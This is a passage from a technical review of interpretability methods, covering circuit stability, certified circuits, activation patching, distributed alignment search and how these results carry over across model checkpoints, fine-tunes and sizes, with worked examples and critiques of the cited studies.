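These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. The filler prompts also mention the recipient twice, and the two-name circuit does slightly better on them than the filler circuit (0.61 against 0.56 in the table above). The studies also count different things. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently, so heads will usually overlap more than edges. Head overlap is the relevant figure for an experimenter who wants to ablate a head on a new task, but it shows only that the head takes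 part in that task. Ablating it could still have a larger or smaller effect there, or the model could compensate for the ablation more fully.

### Different circuits with the same score

All of this assumes that a task has only one circuit. Chen and colleagues searched for counterexamples with an algorithm that learns which edges to keep, adding a penalty for every edge kept in an earlier search. They set everything outside the circuit to zero and counted a prompt as correct if the circuit gave the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's.

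For IOI in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both had 100% accuracy. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. This is about twice the 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Eight other benchmark tasks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5% and 11% and accuracies above 91%.

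They argue that this goes beyond backup heads, because several complete mechanisms seem to be present during normal operation. The evidence for mechanisms being present in normal operation is weaker. A circuit that works when everything else is set to zero is sufficient in isolation, but the intact model may not use it in the same way. When they ran everything except the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, about what guessing would give. Those remaining edges include 93% of the second circuit's edges, so one would expect higher accuracy if the second circuit were an independent mechanism. Either the few edges the two circuits share matter a great deal or the other edges interfere.

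Further searches support the first explanation. Over 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and shared 11 edges. Random sets of this size would share none, and circuits cut down to 11 shared edges still got over 90% of prompts right. From such a core, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This chain alone reached 86.7% accuracy. When they banned all three edges, their search no longer found a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it did find good ones for each word order separately. None of the three edges is therefore strictly necessary.

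The score that a circuit has to match affects how many circuits qualify. Using another algorithm, Chen and colleagues compared a search for circuits that only had to choose the right name of two with a search for circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. The least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of its edges in the first search and 34% in the second. The first requirement is looser, so many different subnetworks can meet it.

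### Equally good circuits on a new distribution

The three-edge chain illustrates what can happen on new prompts. An attention head compares a query with the key at each earlier position, and the match determines how much of that position's value it reads. In the chain, the head's query and key inputs are zero, so it reads equally from every position and outputs an average over the words of the prompt. That average depends on how often each name appears, twice for "John" and once for "Mary", but not on who gave the drink. If the head lowers the probability of the names it reads, as Wang and colleagues found for this one, "Mary" ends up more probable than "John".

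On that reading, the chain solves IOI by counting how often each name appears. A hypothetical circuit could instead find the giver and pick the other name. Both rules always give "Mary" on the standard prompts, so no number of those prompts would distinguish them. The filler version adds a clause about Mary on the phone before "John gave a drink to", so each name appears twice. The counting rule then can't choose between them, but the other rule still gives "Mary".

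Chen and colleagues did not run their circuits on such prompts, so this is a prediction. Testing it would take little compute. Someone with 20 circuits that score nearly the same on the source could run them all on the target and compare their scores. If those scores varied widely, the source score would be a poor predictor of the target score. Similar scores would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the circuits may share a flaw that the intact model does not have.

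Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. An edge that appears irrelevant when ablated alone can therefore matter a great deal once fine-tuning or a second ablation has disabled another edge.

### Certified Circuits

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the components that do not depend on the particular examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a procedure with a guarantee, which works with any discovery algorithm:

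1. Make 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset by deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on each copy.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, and reject it if it is absent from more than $\tau$ of them. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

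$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

A short argument explains the formula. Suppose someone edits $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all the edited examples, and what is left could equally have come from the original dataset. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority if

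$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau,$$

and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for images, $r$ is 1. With $p = 0.99$ and the same $\tau$, it is 59.

The argument by Anani and colleagues shows only that the majority vote on each component stays the same, although they state the result as the certified circuit staying unchanged. Suppose the algorithm always includes a component unless one particular image is in the data. Without the image, the component gets 100% of the votes. If someone adds the image and it appears in 40% of the copies, the component's share drops to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the procedure would now abstain and leave the component out.

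Large values of $r$ also leave each run with very little data. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, so with $p = 0.99$ a copy contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of the copies contain none. This is largely why the result is stable against 59 edits.

The guarantee covers only which components the procedure selects, so the circuit's performance on new inputs has to be measured. Anani and colleagues first did this on ResNet-101, an image classifier. They found a circuit for each of 100 classes using ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, set everything outside it to zero, and measured how often the circuit predicted its class on other image collections. For both kinds of circuit, they report the best score over all circuit sizes.

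| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (same images) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and contexts) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the network's classes) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The certified circuits were also 15% to 52% smaller. Anani and colleagues conclude that they capture the concept better and generalise to new distributions. The scores don't establish this, because each class's circuit was tested only on images assigned to that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 1.00 on crocodiles. This is a real concern because the certified circuits gave the class label to 98% of the ImageNet-O images, which show objects from none of the network's classes. Running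 the crocodile circuit on pictures of other things would show whether it does this. The score also doesn't measure faithfulness to the full network. The network recognises only 7% of the ImageNet-A images, so a circuit that gets 94% right does not reproduce what the network does.

The size of the improvement depended on the network and the algorithm. Certification raised the ImageNet-A score from 0.20 to 0.36 with one other way of scoring components, and from 0.24 to 0.28 with another. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

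The tests on GPT-2 avoid the problem with the image scores, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. The new prompts added distracting clauses. On two of the three tasks, certification gave smaller circuits without reducing accuracy. On IOI, the certified circuit scored 1.00 with 49% of the model's edges, and the ordinary one scored 0.99 with 80%. On a task about comparing years, both scored 1.00, but the certified circuit had only a fifth as many edges. On a harder version of IOI, the two circuits had almost equal numbers of edges, and the certified one scored 0.91 while the ordinary one scored 0.85. That gain is six prompts out of 100, and Anani and colleagues had picked the best of nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ by scoring them on those same prompts.

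The distracting clauses may also have been too easy, because the giver's name appears three times and the recipient's twice in both the example for IOI and the example for the harder version. A circuit that merely counts names could pass both.

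## Activation patching and learned variable locations on held-out inputs

A circuit lists the components that matter for a task, but not the information each one carries. Activation patching can test what a component carries, but as in the Colosseum example, it detects only components that process something that differs between the two prompts. A different pair of prompts can therefore give a different result for the same head.

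### One head and two contrasting prompts

In GPT-2's IOI circuit, some heads in layers 7 and 8 mainly signal whether to ignore the first or the second name, and later heads use the signal to decide which name to copy. Here is a simplified version with one head of each kind. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 when the copying head writes "Mary", −3.5 when it writes "John" and 0 when it writes any other name. Patching one head at a time changes the logit difference by these amounts:

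| Prompt that supplies the activation | Position head | Copying head |
|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | −7 | 0 |
| "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" | 0 | −3.5 |

The first contrasting prompt reverses the order of the names but keeps the answer. On this prompt, the position head signals that the model should ignore the first name, so after the patch the copying head writes "John". The second prompt changes the names but keeps their order, so the position head sends the same signal as on the original prompt. An experimenter who used only the second prompt would conclude that the position head is not involved in the task.

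Heimersheim and Nanda list several other contrasts for this task. Changing who gives the drink, for instance, changes both the recipient's name and its position. They recommend narrow contrasts to find out what a component does, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a whole circuit. Two studies with different contrasts use different interventions, so a disagreement between them is not evidence that an effect failed to carry over.

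### The direction of the patch and the metric

An experimenter can copy activations from a corrupted prompt into an intact one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, which they call denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and the experimenter patches only A:

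| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| It needs only one of them | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

Backup heads resemble the second row, although they usually compensate only partly. A component can therefore look essential in one study and irrelevant in another because the experimenters patched in opposite directions.

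Denoising also tends to identify late components as important. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to recover "Prize", because it already reflects what the earlier components computed, but restoring the head alone isn't, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace".

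The metric matters here too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured patches on IOI by the fraction of the logit difference they removed:

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}.$$

Makelov and colleagues also counted how often a patch made the model choose the wrong name. One patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference on average but changed the choice on only 4.2% of prompts. The logit difference averaged about 3.5 without the patch, so on a typical prompt the patched model still favoured the right name by almost 2. They prefer to measure the fraction of the logit difference removed, because three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer even though none does so alone.

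### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Patching can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. (The maps that Felekis and colleagues study connect two settings, whereas this one connects an algorithm to a single network.)

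*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The model had to say "Yes" if an amount lay between two prices and "No" otherwise. One hypothesis was that it computes two true-or-false variables, $L$ for "above the lower price" and $U$ for "below the upper price", and says "Yes" when both are true.

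They tested this with interchange interventions, in which a variable takes the value it has on another prompt. Suppose the prices are \$1.30 and \$8.55. The amount in the base prompt is \$3.50, so both variables are true. The amount in the donor prompt is \$9.50, so $L$ is true and $U$ is false. Copying $U$'s value from the donor to the base should change the answer to "No", while copying $L$'s value should leave it at "Yes". This distinguishes the variables from the answer, since a part of the network that stored only the donor's answer would produce "No" both times.

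Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. For a variable $V$ and a set $P$ of pairs with base $b$ and donor $d$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,d)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{V\leftarrow V(d)}(b) = A_{V\leftarrow V(d)}(b)\big],$$

where $M$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some papers make the dependence on inputs explicit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs, and requires a match on every pair in it. Even a perfect score is then a claim about those pairs.

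Scores also have to be compared with a baseline. In the Alpaca experiments, choosing a random location for the variable gave an IIA of about 0.5 for the hypothesis with $L$ and $U$, and about 0.6 for two rival hypotheses. A score of 0.7 for one of the rivals is therefore only about 0.1 above its baseline, which makes it much weaker evidence than it may seem.

### Distributed alignment search

The experimenter still has to find where the network holds the variable. A single neuron rarely holds it alone, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the activation. The rows of a matrix $Q$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The intervention replaces the part of the base activation $r_b$ that lies in the subspace with the same part of the donor activation $r_d$:

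$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_b + Q^\top Q\,r_d.$$

For example, suppose the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the base activation is $(2, 1)$ and the donor activation is $(0, 5)$. Their positions along the direction are 2 and 4, so the intervention moves the base by 2 along it, to $(3.2, 2.6)$, and doesn't change the component perpendicular to it. Steering adds the same vector for every input, but here the size of the change depends on both prompts, and it is zero if their activations have the same position along the direction.

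DAS learns $Q$ by gradient descent. It runs the intervention on many pairs, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts $Q$ to reduce the error, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter has to choose the number of directions in advance. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which also learns this number, and found that each variable in Alpaca needed only 5% to 10% of the available dimensions.

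A high IIA on the training pairs is partly a result of this search. For each location it tried, Boundless DAS learned a rotation matrix with 16.8 million parameters, so it could have found a subspace that worked only for those prompts. Freezing the subspace and testing it on different prompts checks for this.

### Frozen subspaces under new prompts

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's layers at several token positions. The two hypotheses in which Alpaca compares the amount with the prices scored 0.90 ($L$ alone) and 0.86 ($L$ and $U$), against a task accuracy of 0.85. Hypotheses based on the midpoint of the two prices and on the price range as a whole scored only 0.70 and 0.72.

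They then changed the prompts in three ways without relearning the subspaces:

| Variables and test prompts | Task accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| $L$: prices used in the search (\$5.49 and \$8.49) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| $L$: new prices (\$2.51 and \$5.51) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $L$ and $U$: original prompts | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| $L$ and $U$: irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| $L$ and $U$: "True" and "False" as the answers | 0.84 | 0.83 |

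These losses are small, and IIA stayed close to task accuracy, which is roughly its ceiling. The new prices are a fairly good test of whether the subspace holds the result of the comparison, because almost every amount above the old lower price is also above the new one, but the result changes for many amounts between \$2.51 and \$5.49.

The table gives the best score over all layers and positions in each test, so two equal scores could come from different layers or positions. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the whole pattern of scores too. Its correlation with the original pattern was 0.99 with irrelevant text, but 0.87 with the new answer words. With the new words, scores fell mainly in the top layers at the last token. In those layers, the model has apparently begun to combine the variables with the words "Yes" and "No", so a subspace from an earlier layer is more likely to still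 work when the output format changes.

The most useful control was a randomly initialised model of the same size, which could not do the task. Boundless DAS still found subspaces in its first layer with an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The IIA of these subspaces fell to zero on the new prompts and in another random model. The robustness tests distinguished chance structure from the structure in Alpaca much better than the original score did.

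Later work compares DAS with other ways of finding variables. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing the rest. For example, a patch that changes a city's country should not change the language the model associates with the city. On Llama2-7B, a version of DAS trained on several such requirements at once gave the best results. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a broader benchmark with four tasks and five models. DAS was again the best method for locating variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

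The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear parts have since made substantial gains on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. These comparisons help experimenters choose a method, but a method's overall rank doesn't show how well any particular subspace will generalize. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) likewise distinguishes success on a second data split from invariance to a new input format.

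### Predicting errors on unfamiliar prompts

A subspace that holds a variable the model needs may also help predict when the model will fail. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used DAS to locate variables on familiar prompts, then tried to predict whether the model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly.

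Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for IOI:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar test prompt and record the subspace that indicates whether the recipient is the first or the second name.
3. Insert this value into several of the familiar prompts.
4. Check how reliably the model now picks the name in that position. The more reliably it does, the more likely its answer to the test prompt is to be right.

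Suppose the recipient is the second name in the test prompt. If a familiar prompt begins with Mary and John, the patched model should answer "John". If it doesn't, the model probably failed to compute the position properly on the test prompt.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two older approaches. One uses the probabilities the model gives its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe on the prompt's last token to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

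The tasks were IOI, the price task (PriceTag), questions from RAVEL and MMLU, and an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP. The table shows six of the ten changes tested. The confidence column gives the best of four variants in each row, which slightly favours that approach.

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
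| PriceTag: currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI: names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP: new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| UnlearnHP: longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

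Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage is small compared with the variation between runs on reworded UnlearnHP prompts, but it is large on the price and IOI tasks. On the price task, the last-token probe did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts (0.955 against 0.907), but it lost most of its accuracy when the currency format changed, presumably because it relied on features that correlated with correct answers only in the original format.

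The gain on MMLU may be smaller because the researchers could specify only a small part of how the model answers the questions, which range from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. The method requires knowing at least part of the algorithm and running the model several extra times for each prediction.

These results support only half of carry-over. Counterfactual simulation takes the subspace's value from the unfamiliar prompt but runs the rest of the computation on a familiar one. It therefore tests whether the model still writes the variable in the usual place, but not whether the later layers would still read it from there on the unfamiliar prompt. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing the latter, because they ran the whole intervention on the changed prompts.

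A high IIA also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Huang and colleagues found that predictions generally improved as IIA rose, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted errors poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, so checking them reveals little about what goes wrong later.

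### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch can have exactly the predicted effect without changing anything the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it. Its hidden activation is $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The signal passes through $h_3$. $h_1$ has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero for every $x$.

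Take a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Now patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead. The inputs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but moving the activation along it changes $h_2$ too:

$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2\times 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The patch has the same effect, although it never changes $h_3$. It uses the variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one.

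The difference matters when the inputs change. Suppose $h_1$ is zero on all inputs in the target setting. The outputs stay the same because they don't depend on $h_1$. Patching $h_3$ still works, but patching along the other direction does nothing because the base and donor no longer differ along it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to IOI, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the fraction of the logit difference that each patch removed:

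| Patched activation | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden activation don't affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction in those dimensions, most of the patch's effect disappeared, even though that part can't influence the model by itself. Removing the disconnected part made little difference in the residual stream, where they treated whatever the three main copying heads don't read as disconnected. They consider the residual stream safer in general because every earlier component at that token position has to write to it, so no signal there can bypass the patch.

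Their test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts, so the misleading direction had worked on held-out prompts. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. New prompts show that such a patch is misleading only if they disturb the correlation it relies on, as the change to $h_1$ did in the toy network.

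*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of DAS, objects that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. It attributes the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how they trained and evaluated the subspaces. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the toy network. Rotating its hidden coordinates turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal, so the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, which makes the distinction less arbitrary.

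A patching effect may not carry over to a new setting if it depends on a correlation that the setting breaks, and this matters more for carry-over than whether "illusion" is a fair word for the effect. A quick check is to remove the disconnected part of the subspace and patch again. If most of the effect disappears, the subspace is a poor candidate for use on new inputs.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

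DAS searches only linear subspaces, but causal abstraction doesn't require this. One could apply any reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activation, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then apply the inverse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it.

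The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network solves the task, and that it has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Language models seem to meet these conditions approximately. Under these assumptions, an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the prompt from the activation, computes the value of the algorithm's variable, and stores it in the coordinates the experimenter will swap. After the swap, it outputs an activation that makes the network produce the required answer.

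Trained maps came close to this in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI. The maps reached an IIA of 100% at all sizes, even when the models had random weights and so could not do the task. With a linear map, however, the largest model's IIA rose with its accuracy during training and approached 100% only at the end.

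One reply is to allow only linear maps. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) does this, and also compares the results with random subspaces and tests transfer between types of prompt. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the restriction some support by noting that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. However, smaller networks do sometimes use non-linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps. The restriction also does not rule out dormant pathways, since Makelov and colleagues found theirs with a single linear direction.

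The dilemma affects how we interpret the progress on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The non-linear methods may have scored higher because they found variables that DAS misses, or because their more flexible maps did part of the computation themselves.

### How much held-out tests can settle

Testing on held-out prompts excludes many maps that memorise their training data, because a lookup table has no entries for new prompts. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on IOI prompts with one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low. This is consistent with their theorem, which shows that a perfect map exists but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples.

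A good score on held-out prompts can't prove that the network follows the algorithm. The theorem covers those prompts too, so for any algorithm that solves the task, some map fits both the training and held-out sets perfectly. The score is evidence only to the extent that a search using the training set alone was unlikely to find such a map, which depends on how flexible the map is and how much the two sets differ. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, maps for random networks did generalise to unseen prompts of the same kind.

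Given enough different names in training, a flexible map could also learn a general rule for comparing the names in a prompt and computing the order. It would then succeed on new names even if the network never makes that comparison, because the network only has to preserve the words. Failure is also ambiguous, because the network may represent the variable even if the map has learned a poor way of reading it.

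One control is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the network and run the same held-out test, as Wu and colleagues did with linear subspaces. If the map also succeeds there, its success probably comes from the map itself rather than from anything the network learned. If it succeeds only on the trained network, it relies on something the network learned, but the patch may still not use the model's normal pathway.

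## Checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and sizes of one model family

Most of the experiments so far tested an intervention only in the model where it was built. But developers usually make several versions of a model. They save checkpoints during training, fine-tune the result for chat or mathematics, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and release the same design in several sizes. Testing an intervention across these versions is an intermediate case between testing it in a single model and testing it across unrelated ones.

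A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but includes no step that renumbers the heads or the entries of the residual stream, and Sweeney found that fine-tuned models mostly keep the base model's numbering. An experimenter can therefore ablate head 3 of layer 21 in both models, or add the same vector to both. Models of different sizes share no weights, even if one developer trained them on the same data. They also differ in width and number of heads, so the experimenter has to search each model separately for the heads or vectors to use.

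A rough calculation shows how much shared coordinates matter. Suppose the read-out is linear, the target's own vector points along it, and the carried vector has the same length. The transfer ratio is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If fine-tuning has turned the direction by 60°, the ratio is 0.5. In a separately trained model of the same width $d$ with unrelated coordinates, the ratio could be positive or negative, and its magnitude would typically be about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$.

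Finding the same mechanism in a related model is different from reusing an intervention there, and either can succeed when the other fails. To find the mechanism, researchers run a new search for components that do the same job. To reuse the intervention, they apply the original vector or list of heads unchanged.

### Circuits across training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in the Pythia models, a family with 154 public checkpoints for each size. Every size learned from the same dataset, over 300 billion tokens of training. The search covered models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and four tasks:

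- IOI.
- Choosing a pronoun that fits a name ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he").
- Giving an end year later than the start year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17").
- Matching a verb to its subject ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are").

At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

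Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 started copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5, which made the next item in a sequence more likely (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this function late in training, just as head 0 of layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

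The IOI algorithm was much steadier. Tigges and colleagues divided it into steps, and for each step calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could feed this step}}.$$

For example, if ablating the expected heads lowers the logit difference by 1.4 and ablating all the candidates lowers it by 2, the expected heads account for 70% of the step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and they were high in the larger models too. Unlike the others, the 160-million-parameter model did not use a separate type of head to detect repeated names.

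These results are evidence that the mechanism can be found again at each checkpoint. The experimenters selected the heads anew each time, keeping only those that passed a test for the expected behaviour and whose ablation hurt performance. Ablating head 6 of layer 4 at 100 billion tokens would probably have a quite different effect from ablating it at 10 billion, because by then the head no longer copies names.

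Larger models tended to have circuits with more components (correlations between model size and circuit size were 0.6 to 0.9). Ablating one copying head may therefore have less effect in a larger model, even if the algorithm is the same. All four tasks were easy enough for small models to learn, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks could allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### The same heads after fine-tuning

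Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested direct reuse. Their task was to read which object is in each of seven boxes and then complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In the base model Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads. They kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and measured accuracy:

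| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, few weights trained | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights trained | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 0.01, so the list of heads carried over.

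The fine-tuned models reuse the old circuit less completely than the faithfulness scores suggest. In Goat, fine-tuning raised the full model's accuracy by 16 points but the old circuit's by only 7, or 44% of that gain. In FLoat, the old circuit achieved 38% of the gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched for new circuits in these two models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. They also left every MLP intact, so any improvement that fine-tuning made in the MLPs was credited to the old circuit.

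They then checked what the heads do. Some pass on the position of the correct object. If an experimenter patches the outputs of these heads from a prompt that asks about the third box into one that asks about the first, the model should name the third object. The same heads had this effect in all four models. Other heads, which act last, use the position to fetch the object's name.

To find out where the improvement comes from, Prakash and colleagues patched between models, with the same input $x$ in both:

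$$f_{\text{base}}(x) \leftarrow f_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x).$$

Replacing the outputs of the fetching heads in Llama with those from Goat or FLoat raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Replacing the outputs of the position heads also raised accuracy substantially. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning improved a mechanism Llama already had.

The result for the position heads is better evidence for this than the result for the fetching heads. The fetching heads' output already reflects everything the fine-tuned model computed earlier, so patching it into Llama may simply copy over the fine-tuned model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this bias towards late components. Patching the position heads requires Llama's own later heads to use the imported position, so the two models must encode positions in compatible ways.

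### Tasks that the base model cannot do

Llama could already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that fine-tuning may work differently when the base model does poorly at the task. They chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that Pythia-1.4B mostly got wrong. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for instance, fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 18% to 79%.

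At successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, they searched for a circuit containing 5% of the edges. Their measure of change is

$$\text{change rate} = 100\% \times \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N},$$

where $c_i$ counts the nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit in the $i$-th of $n$ steps between checkpoints, and $N$ is how many the circuit had at the start. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes on three tasks. Edges also changed more than nodes in two other models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and under several methods of fine-tuning. The changes became smaller as training went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components into a new circuit.

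Part of the gap between edge changes and node changes comes from how the measure works. Suppose a head has ten edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces four of them. Four edges leave and four enter, which is an edge change of 80%, but the head stays, so the node change is zero. The measure also counts edges that leave and come back. If 10 of 100 edges drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, the average change is 10%, although the circuit ends up as it began. Some of the measured change could also be noise, given how much Rai and colleagues' circuits varied between two halves of one dataset.

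A further test suggests that the edge changes aren't only noise. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, giving more trainable weights to the five layers where edges had changed most. Accuracy on problems with numbers up to 300 reached 82.7%, against 77.5% when they gave the extra weights to five random layers. The model also did better on the other four tasks when the extra weights went to the chosen layers, by 0.5 to 10.5 points.

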